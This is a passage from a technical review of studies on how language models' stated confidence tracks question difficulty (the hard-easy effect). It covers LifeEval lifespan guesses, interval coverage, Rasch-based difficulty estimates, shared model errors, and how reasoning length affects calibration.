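| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | −0.4 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | −1.4 | 0.180 |
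| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | −0.1 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | −4.2 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | +9.8 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | +5.3 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | +10.4 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | +18.5 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | +11.5 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | +26.8 | 0.996 |

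The average coefficient was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B guessed about equally well, within 4 points of the maximum achievable average of 56.8%, whereas accuracy on the LSAT puzzles ranged from 29% to 97%. The differences between models on LifeEval come almost entirely from the confidence they stated in their guesses.

At one extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly depended on the question, even when one guess had to be within 1 year and another within 20. Its expected calibration error equaled its mean overconfidence, 26.7 points, as it would if the model had written about 80% every time. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed the difficulty almost point for point.

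The overall gap is a poor guide to the hard-easy effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about twice as overconfident as GPT-4o on average, yet its coefficient was less than a third as large. Subtracting 10 points from all of Flash's confidence figures would nearly fix its calibration, while GPT-4o needs a different correction for each radius.

Flash's low coefficient is another reason to doubt the grouping. Flash was one of the four models that solved nearly all the LSAT puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 solved fewer than half. The two Claude models can answer with or without an extended chain of thought, and their low LSAT scores suggest that they mostly answered without one. If so, the comparison is partly between newer and older models. The fairest comparison in the table is probably between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Their coefficients are 0.782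 and 0.053.

The two groups also differed in how finely they reported confidence. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers and reasoning models in 61.1%. Four of the six chat models gave only multiples of 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from a model that reports whole percentages with no preference for round numbers. People also round their probabilities, and Michael and colleagues suggest that models learned the habit from human writing. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, so it can't create a gap of 25 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its answers and still had a coefficient of only 0.180.

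### Noisy confidence or ignored information

Earlier, the algebra of calibration gave a benchmark for the coefficient: a calibrated model has a coefficient of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between its confidence and its true chance of success. Michael and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The following rough check is not in their paper:

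| Group | Correlation | 1 − r² | Reported coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.168 |
| Chat models | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.732 |

The reported coefficients are close to what calibrated but noisy confidence would produce. On this reading, the problem with the chat models' confidence is that it carries little information, not that it varies too little for the information it carries.

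The check is crude. It squares the average correlation, which gives a smaller number than averaging the squared correlations when the models differ. If the six chat models had correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.48, the mean of their benchmarks would be about 0.67 instead of 0.77, and the reported 0.732 would be above it. The benchmark also assumes that difficulty is measured by the model's own chance of success, whereas Michael and colleagues used the best achievable chance. The two are nearly the same for models that guess well but differ more for Llama 3.1 8B.

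Calibration is the weakest assumption. The reasoning models met it on average, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% true chance. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% true chance, so they were about 14 points too confident overall. 1 − r² doesn't measure this overconfidence.

Matching the benchmark also doesn't show that the chat models are free of the hard-easy effect. A low correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right is understandable when a model can't detect the difficulty, but in LifeEval the prompt states the radius. A rule that used only the radius and ignored the person's age and sex would do much better than most chat models. From the life table, the best achievable chance of being right for men, averaged over starting ages from 0 to 100, is roughly 19% at a radius of 1 year, 50% at 5, 73% at 10 and 93% at 20. A model that made the best guess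 each time and stated only those four numbers as its confidence would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the true chance and a coefficient of about 0.27. Five of the six chat models and Claude Sonnet 4 had larger coefficients.

Turning a radius into a probability takes some knowledge of how widely lifespans vary, but a model needs no statistics to see that a 20-year range is easier to hit than a 1-year range. The chat models' guesses were also nearly as good as the reasoning models'. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the general explanation of the hard-easy effect, but neither luck in the scores nor undetectable difficulty can explain the results of their lifespan test. The remaining explanation for most of the chat models is that their confidence responds weakly to a number printed in the question.

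### Models that may have memorized the tables

The life table is public and was probably in the training data of most of the models. A model that has memorized it can use it to estimate how likely its guess is to be right. This is a legitimate way to be well calibrated, but it makes a low coefficient weaker evidence that the model can judge its own uncertainty on questions where no table exists.

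Michael and colleagues examined the written reasoning in all 8,261 answers to the 751 questions that every model had completed. A keyword search for signs of the table flagged 76% of them, which was far too many because it also matched general remarks about life expectancy. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each answer, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22%, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%. They recalculated the coefficients using only the answers with no evidence.

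| Model | Answers with strong evidence | Answers with no evidence | Coefficient, all answers | Coefficient, no-evidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 45 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 35 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| o3 | 50.1% | 36 | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 261 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 252 | 0.941 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 238 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
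| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 709 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 483 | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 692 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 731 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 706 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

The group averages barely changed, to 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the hard-easy effect doesn't depend on memorization. Their conclusion is convincing for the chat models, since three of them showed almost no sign of having memorized the table and still had coefficients from 0.60 to 0.99.

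It is much less convincing for the reasoning models. Three of the five had only 35 to 45 of 751 answers left, and all five had clean answers on only three questions. o3's coefficient more than doubled on its 36 clean answers, which could be chance or could mean that o3 adjusts less well when it isn't recalling the table. The clean answers are also a skewed sample of the questions. DeepSeek-R1's were harder than usual, with an average true chance of 46.7%, against 54.4% for its full set.

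Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 is the fairest way to judge the effect of reasoning, but it is also the comparison most confounded by memorization. R1 drew on specific table values in more than 70% of its answers, and V3 did so in fewer than 1%. R1's reasoning may have helped it recall the table, think harder about uncertainty, or both, and any of these could explain its low coefficient. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 are reliable because both models have hundreds of clean answers and low coefficients. But if they answered without extended reasoning, their results are evidence that newer models handle the radius better than Claude Haiku 3 did, and the benefit of reasoning remains unproven on this test.

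The screening would miss a model that recalled the table without quoting it, because the judge could see only what the model wrote. Another weakness is that the judge was one of the 11 models under test.

### Asking for a range at a fixed confidence

LifeEval fixes the width of the range and asks the model for its confidence. Other researchers fix the confidence and ask the model for a range wide enough to justify it. A model's 90% ranges should contain the true answer 90% of the time, and if they contain it less often, the model is overconfident.

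Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small models this way in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using estimation puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%. The requested level had no clear effect, just as the radius had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 3's confidence. When the researchers built ranges from the model's token probabilities instead, coverage was 85%, 89% and 90%, so the token probabilities reflected the model's uncertainty better than its written ranges did.

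One proposed explanation for the flat line is the perception tunnel hypothesis, in which a model works from a random slice of its own beliefs and ignores the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range drawn from it covers 0.90 × 65%, or 59%, and a 99% range covers 64%. Coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested confidence level. The hypothesis roughly fits the data, but nobody has observed the slice directly. It also wouldn't explain the results on LifeEval's easy questions, where the tested models were not sure enough of a 20-year range, because a model that ignored the tails would be too sure.

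Newer models do widen their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not enough. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as a year's silver shortage. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained 79.1% of the answers, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. Three slightly older models also gave 80% and 95% ranges. Their ranges widened as the requested confidence rose, but the gap between requested and actual coverage grew.

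Their evidence on difficulty is weaker. Models could search a collection of news articles before answering, and coverage fell from about 86% on questions where they searched once to 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko treat the number of searches as a sign of difficulty, which is plausible. On that reading, overconfidence grew with difficulty from about 4 points to 25, since the requested confidence was always 90%. But the figures pool all 11 models, so a model that searches a lot and has low coverage would produce some of the same trend. Qin and Andriushchenko also report that models give wider ranges where their estimates are further off. To compare questions whose answers differ in size, they divided both the width and the error by the true answer. Both ratios are large when the true answer is unexpectedly small, so some of the relation would appear even if models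 never adjusted their ranges.

### How far the lifespan result reaches

Every model in the LifeEval study dates from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on models from late 2026. The results above suggest that newer models would make better use of the radius, but not that the effect would disappear.

The subject is also narrow. LifeEval's questions are all alike, and the difficulty of an ordinary request rarely appears as a number in the prompt. A model could learn to convert a radius into a probability and still miss that a legal question is unusually tricky. Research on other human outcomes gives some support to the result for chat models. *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested 17 models on five tasks that involved predicting facts about people from survey data. As with lifespans, the available information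 left the outcomes uncertain. Instruction-tuned models gave answer probabilities near the extremes however uncertain the outcome was. Asking the models to state a risk in words gave much better calibration.

The advantage of reasoning models may not carry over to longer work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and asked again during tasks with many steps. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. In LifeEval a model makes one guess about a quantity whose distribution it may have memorized, whereas in a long task it has to judge its own unfinished work.

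Don Moore, who co-wrote LifeEval, has since designed two studies that compare people and language models on the same task, which LifeEval did not do. The first, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), asks for a whole probability distribution instead of a single probability, and counts a distribution narrower than the true one as excessive certainty. In the second, people and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own score and other people's. The Social Science Prediction Platform invited forecasts of its results until November 30, 2026, under the title *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*. The second study asks about scores and certainty separately, so a model that is sure it did badly when it did well would count as both underestimating itself and being too certain. LifeEval's single probability does not separate these two errors.

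## Difficulty measured from other models or repeated attempts

Anyone could calculate the difficulty of the lifespan questions from mortality tables. For most questions this isn't possible, so researchers have to estimate difficulty from results. A single answer from the tested model is a poor basis because it depends on luck as well as difficulty. Researchers can instead use the error rate of other models, a Rasch model, or the tested model's success rate over many attempts. All three methods largely remove the effect of luck, but none shows whether the tested model could have noticed that a question was hard.

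### Three estimates of difficulty

The simplest estimate of a problem's difficulty is the share of other models that get it wrong. If five of seven fail, the difficulty is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. An example in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tested model must be left out of the count. The problem says that √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option, then chose the right one on all seven rewordings, so relying on its first answer alone would make an easy problem look hard. Qwen was the only one of the study's eight models to fail the original, so the difficulty is 0.125 with Qwen in the count and zero without it.

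Difficulty estimates from a few models are noisy. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' difficulty rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC, a set of American competition problems, but only 0.46 on HARP, another set of mathematics problems. Rankings from all eight models together correlated moderately with human difficulty labels, at 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP.

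This noise can't create a hard-easy effect, because it is unrelated to the tested model's luck. But it can make a real effect look smaller, as sorting by too few runs does, because it puts some hard questions in the easy group and some easy ones in the hard group.

The Rasch model gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

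In the Rasch model, a language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A researcher estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of every language model's right and wrong answers. If every language model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the error rate does. Unlike the error rate, it also predicts each language model's chance of success on each question, which the researcher can compare with that model's stated confidence.

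The prediction assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model, and this is often false. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose scores differed by seven right answers out of 5,761. The Rasch model would give both almost the same chance of answering any given question correctly, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on a type of logic puzzle. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by four right answers on a 250-question task, but one was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

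Questions that every model fails are another problem, since the results can't show how much harder they are than the rest. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to results from 32 models. All 32 failed the same 43 of 500 coding problems and 30 of 500 mathematics problems on every run. The difficulty ranking of the other questions hardly changed when the researchers removed any one model.

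Repeated attempts measure how hard a question is for the tested model itself, so they don't require the assumption that difficulty is shared across models. With 32 attempts per question, a model that states its exact chances of being correct would show a hard-easy coefficient of only about 0.06 from luck alone, if those chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. But repeated attempts take a lot of compute, and they add no information when a model makes the same mistake every time.

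### Mistakes that models share

When difficulty is estimated only from other models, the tested model's luck doesn't affect the estimate, but misconceptions it shares with those models still do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

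*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger version of the same pattern on a legal benchmark. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared mistakes can make a calibrated model show a hard-easy effect. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions with 90% confidence each and gets 90 right, so its calibration is perfect. It fails the other ten because it learned an outdated rule, and nothing in the wording of those questions signals the problem. Seven other models learned the same rule and fail the same ten questions, so those questions count as hard even when difficulty is measured only from the other seven models. The tested model is 90 points overconfident on them and 10 points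 underconfident on the other 90.

This is the hidden-difficulty problem that Gigerenzer and colleagues raised about quiz questions. Difficulty estimates from other models can therefore show that a gap comes from more than selection on the tested model's luck, but not that the model failed to use available information. Showing that also requires evidence that the model had a signal of difficulty.

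### Signals that follow difficulty

Bao and colleagues looked for such signals. They gave eight models 500 problems from each of the two mathematics sets and defined a problem's difficulty as the error rate of the other seven models. For some models they also sampled seven more answers to each problem, grouped answers with the same meaning, and calculated

answer entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

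The entropy of the seven answers is 0 if they all agree and 0.68 if they split four to three. Token entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities of the possible next tokens and averages the result over the whole written solution. The table gives rank correlations with difficulty, where a positive number means more doubt on harder problems.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | HARP, right answers only | E2H-AMC, right answers only |
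|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Answer entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Self-rated difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.39 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Confidence in words | 0.29 | 0.34 | – | – |

The rows average over different numbers of models, from four to eight, but answer entropy beat token entropy for every model that had both measures. One likely reason is that token entropy covers every token in the solution, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the final answer is right.

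The columns for right answers show that answer entropy followed difficulty even among problems the model had solved. It therefore carries information about the problem itself and doesn't only detect the model's mistakes, which are more common on hard problems. Its correlation with difficulty, pooled over both sets, was much weaker on wrong answers (0.14), where a user most needs the signal, than on right answers (0.44). Some of this drop is to be expected, since the problems a model fails are mostly hard and vary less in difficulty.

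Stated confidence did only a little better than token entropy. The researchers asked for it in a separate prompt that didn't include an answer, as Xu and colleagues did in their calibration method, so a bias toward an answer the model had already given can't explain the weak result. Models did somewhat better when asked to rate the problem's difficulty, but their ratings may separate only the extremes. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that rated graduate economics exam problems without solving them could identify the very hardest, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success rate.

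Rank correlations depend only on order, so these results show that the models have some signal of difficulty, but not that their confidence changes enough with difficulty.

### Right and wrong answers at the same difficulty

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested whether stated confidence reflects anything besides difficulty. They used four models and nine benchmarks, from multiple-choice questions to software repairs. They measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other three models had solved it, which gives four levels, and compared right and wrong answers only within the same level.

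Their measure was AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of right from wrong answers scores 1. Stated confidence scored 0.765 over all questions and 0.74 with difficulty held constant. Holding difficulty constant made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, it lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.75, so much of the confidence signal came from telling hard problems from easy ones.

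Questions that all three models solved can still differ a good deal in difficulty, and some of the 0.74 may come from those differences. Comparing attempts at the same task removes them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game and, at every step, estimates its chance of success. In the first three steps, its confidence separated tasks it tended to complete from tasks it tended to fail with an AUROC of 0.825. The AUROC for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.70), based on only 20 tasks. The agent's confidence reflected which tasks were hard for it much more than which attempts were going wrong. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.61 doesn't measure how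 much difficulty the three-model score missed.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can't show a hard-easy effect. Mean confidence and accuracy at each of the four difficulty levels in Zhang and colleagues' study would test for one directly, but they don't give these figures. Their benchmark results allow a rougher check, so the table compares MMLU-Pro with SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that the models found harder. The slope calculation treats all the calibration error as overconfidence.

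| Model | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro / SuperGPQA | ECE of stated confidence | Implied confidence slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% / 58% | 11.7 / 31.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% / 71% | 7.6 / 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86% / 66% | 8.7 / 25.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% / 67% | 2.5 / 5.9 | 0.8 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points for all four models, but only Claude's confidence fell by a similar amount. Claude's errors are small enough that its slope must be at least 0.58, whether they reflect overconfidence or underconfidence. The other three models' confidence barely changed, although it separated right from wrong answers on these benchmarks nearly as well as Claude's did. On SuperGPQA, for example, Claude's AUROC was 0.70 and the others' ranged from 0.64 to 0.67.

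### Forecasts checked against 32 attempts

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models before each task how likely they were to complete it, then let them try up to 32 times. The tasks involve working in a computer's command line, for example to repair a program or set up a server. The models saw only the task description before forecasting, and the researchers averaged five forecasts per task. GLM-5.2 is a large model with 744 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B is a small one, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for this kind of work. The slopes in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

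| Model | Success, TBLite / Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, TBLite / Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Implied confidence slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% / 62.3% | +13 / +15 | 0.81 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% / 31.5% | +22 / +24 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% / 21.6% | +38 / +41 | 0.85 |

All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks, and slightly more so on the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. But the hard-easy effect is small. Confidence fell by 8 to 22 points from the easier benchmark to the harder one, nearly as much as success did, and with about 100 tasks in each benchmark, an increase of 2 or 3 points in overconfidence could easily be chance. Most of the error is a constant excess of confidence, which is a different problem from insensitivity to difficulty, as earlier sections explain.

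The forecasts adjusted much less to the model's own ability. Qwen3.5-9B completed fewer tasks than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but was more confident, at about 80% to Tmax-9B's 77% on one and 63% to 56% on the other. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan et al., 2025), an earlier study of advance forecasts, also found that every model overestimated its success on 1,140 Python tasks, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve.

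Repeated attempts are most useful for studying single tasks. On a task involving authentication over a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen in none. Even if Qwen's true success rate had been 10%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all 32 attempts, so luck can't explain its error. On another task, Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Qwen's forecasts therefore responded to difficulty on some tasks but not on others.

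Both benchmarks label their tasks by difficulty, but Suvarna and colleagues report overconfidence only for each benchmark as a whole. Their data would support a better test, which would use half of each model's attempts to sort the tasks by difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

### Telling the model how hard the question is

If models are overconfident on hard questions partly because they can't detect the difficulty, telling them how hard a question is should help. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 models and 100 medical questions. Each model answered under five prompts, and the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the results. They then showed each model its first answer and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. In one condition, the prompt also gave the average chance of a wrong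 answer to that question, calculated from the Rasch model.

The researchers scored each model by how far its stated chance of error, c, was from the chance e that the Rasch model gave for it, averaged over the questions:

alignment error = −[e × ln(c) + (1 − e) × ln(1 − c)]

If e is 30%, stating 30% gives a score of 0.61, the best possible. Stating 1% gives 1.39 and stating 0.001% gives 3.45, so the score is much worse near certainty.

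The hint significantly reduced the alignment error, by 0.67 across the 20 models, and left their measured ability unchanged. Among the seven most able models, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, with its error falling from 4.13 to 1.59. GPT-5's error was already 1.06 and fell only to 1.00. Asking the models to reflect on their answers without giving them the hint made no significant difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rose to 5.87.

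The hint came from the tested models' own results on the same questions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias. Each model supplied only about a twentieth of the results behind the hint, so its own answers are a small part of the problem. A larger problem is that the hint and the score both depend on the same Rasch difficulties, so a model of average ability could get a nearly perfect score by repeating the hint without judging its own answer. The score also ignores whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show that the hint helped models recognise their mistakes.

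It does show that models adjust their stated confidence when the prompt gives them a figure for difficulty. The alignment error is unsigned, so the results don't show whether the improvement came from less overconfidence on hard questions or less underconfidence on easy ones. A fairer test would calculate the hint from models not under test and score the stated probabilities against new answers. Even then, the hint requires marked answers from other models to the same question, which are rarely available when a user has just asked it.

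## Reasoning models and training that rewards accurate confidence

A difficulty hint in the prompt changes a model's stated confidence, but someone has to supply the hint. A reasoning model might instead estimate a problem's difficulty while solving it, as the reasoning models' good results on LifeEval suggest. On other tasks, longer reasoning lowers confidence on hard problems in some studies and raises it in others. Training a model to state accurate confidence works better, although the trained model can still adjust too little to difficulty.

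### Frontier models on an easy and a harder task

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested frontier models in September 2026. In the easy task, the models read values from pictures of charts and tables. In the harder task, they answered 41 financial questions by finding and combining facts from a folder of documents, which held either only the relevant files or many irrelevant ones as well. The table's averages for the document task come from Sánchez's published confidence bins.

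| Model | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, relevant files only | 89.4% | 91.8% | +2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, irrelevant files added | 80.5% | 88.2% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, relevant files only | 82.9% | 98.5% | +15.6 |
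| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, irrelevant files added | 78.9% | 97.7% | +18.8 |

Both models' accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points from the charts to the fuller folder, while their confidence fell by about 1 point or less, so both had a confidence slope below 0.1. Fable 5 was underconfident on the easy task (the charts) and overconfident on the hard one (the fuller folder).

The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, but the document questions can also be compared with each other, because each is labeled with the number of linked look-ups it needs, from two to five. Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol got 100% right on questions with two look-ups and 67% on questions with five. It gave at least 90% confidence on every question, so its mean confidence differed by at most 10 points between the two groups, and its slope was at most 0.3. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, though.

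The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader was too strict. For example, it rejected "$8.4M" when the official answer was "$8.4 million". When Sánchez accepted such equivalents, 46 of about 1,470 answers changed from wrong to right, which would raise accuracy by 3 percentage points if the changes were spread evenly. A provisional rescoring also cut the share of wrong answers with at least 80% confidence from 72% to about 50% across the six models tested. The strict grading made the harder task look harder than it was, so the true slopes are probably somewhat higher.

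### Confidence before and after solving

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how solving a problem changes a model's confidence. Before attempting each question, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving it. They then answered it in a new prompt, and finally saw their answer and estimated the chance that it was right. The study used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

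| Model | Questions | ECE before solving | ECE after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 48.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 34.1 | 47.2 |

Both estimates refer to the same answer, so confidence changed but accuracy did not. If the errors were mostly overconfidence, solving the logic puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's confidence by about 20 points and raised Claude's by about 13. Claude's confidence also became worse at separating right from wrong answers to the puzzles, with AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70. In mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.79.

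Kale suggests that writing out extended reasoning sometimes creates false certainty. The experiment is a weak test of this because it capped every reply at 450 tokens, while reasoning models often write thousands. The cap may have cut off some puzzle solutions before they reached an answer. Claude's confidence may also have risen because models tend to trust an answer more when the prompt presents it as their own, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. The study doesn't give accuracy for each kind of question, so a confidence slope can't be calculated.

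Solving also reduced calibration error on 201 questions that native speakers wrote in Marathi about local news from the Indian state of Maharashtra. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 42 to 29 points and Claude's from 38 to 26, but both models were still much worse calibrated than on English trivia. Translating the English questions into Marathi had changed calibration little, so scarce knowledge is a more likely cause of this gap than the language, although the local questions also differed in other ways.

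### When longer reasoning raises confidence

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) contains a formal argument that longer reasoning can inflate confidence. If a model settles on a tentative answer at the start, its later reasoning tends to support that answer, because each token depends on the text before it. If the model's confidence depends on how consistently its reasoning supports the answer, confidence rises with length, while the chance of being right stays the same as when the model chose the answer. Models usually write more on hard questions, so confidence would rise most where accuracy is lowest, and the hard-easy effect would grow.

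The argument assumes that the model always keeps its first answer. Reasoning models often change theirs, and longer reasoning can then improve the answer or reveal reasons to doubt it.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting and found that calibration error grew as the models reasoned more. The error rose 7 points from the low to the high setting for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because the models got all of these questions wrong, the increase can only come from higher confidence. The same increase in confidence would have improved calibration on questions they got right.

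*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger change in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's overconfidence on statements from climate reports rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. On cancer-hazard assessments, it rose from 16 to 36 points with 320 tokens. The model had to predict how confident experts had been in each statement, so these figures measure how much it exaggerated the experts' certainty, not how much it overrated its own answers.

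*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several valid solutions. Longer chains of thought went with lower confidence, and they reduced overconfidence substantially as the tasks became more complex. With short chains, confidence stayed high while the share of solutions the model found dropped sharply. The studies may differ because searching for several solutions keeps producing evidence that the current list is incomplete, whereas a model with a single answer can use its extra reasoning to justify that answer. No study has compared the two kinds of task directly.

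### Response length on the hardest questions

A model that detects difficulty might also write more. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every question in two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, ten times. A question counted as easy for a model if it answered correctly all ten times and hard if it answered incorrectly all ten times.

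These labels alone can't show that models recognise difficulty, because a long, rambling answer may itself cause the failure. Su and colleagues therefore compared the two models. On MATH questions that DeepScaleR got right every time, it wrote an average of 1,691 tokens when the other model also found the question easy, and 2,833 when the other model did not.

On hard questions, response length no longer consistently increased with difficulty. If it had, each model would have written more on questions that both models always failed than on questions that only the other model always failed. On MATH, the distilled model did write more, with 6,500 tokens against 5,412, but DeepScaleR wrote less, with 5,846 against 6,646. Neither model showed a significant difference on GSM8K. Su and colleagues conclude that models don't consistently recognise difficulty beyond their abilities.

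The 8,000-token limit on each answer may explain part of this. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably hit the limit and could not have grown longer on harder questions. Length is also only an indirect sign of confidence. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the probabilities the models assigned to their own tokens rose steadily with their success rate, even among the hardest questions.

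### A reward for accurate confidence

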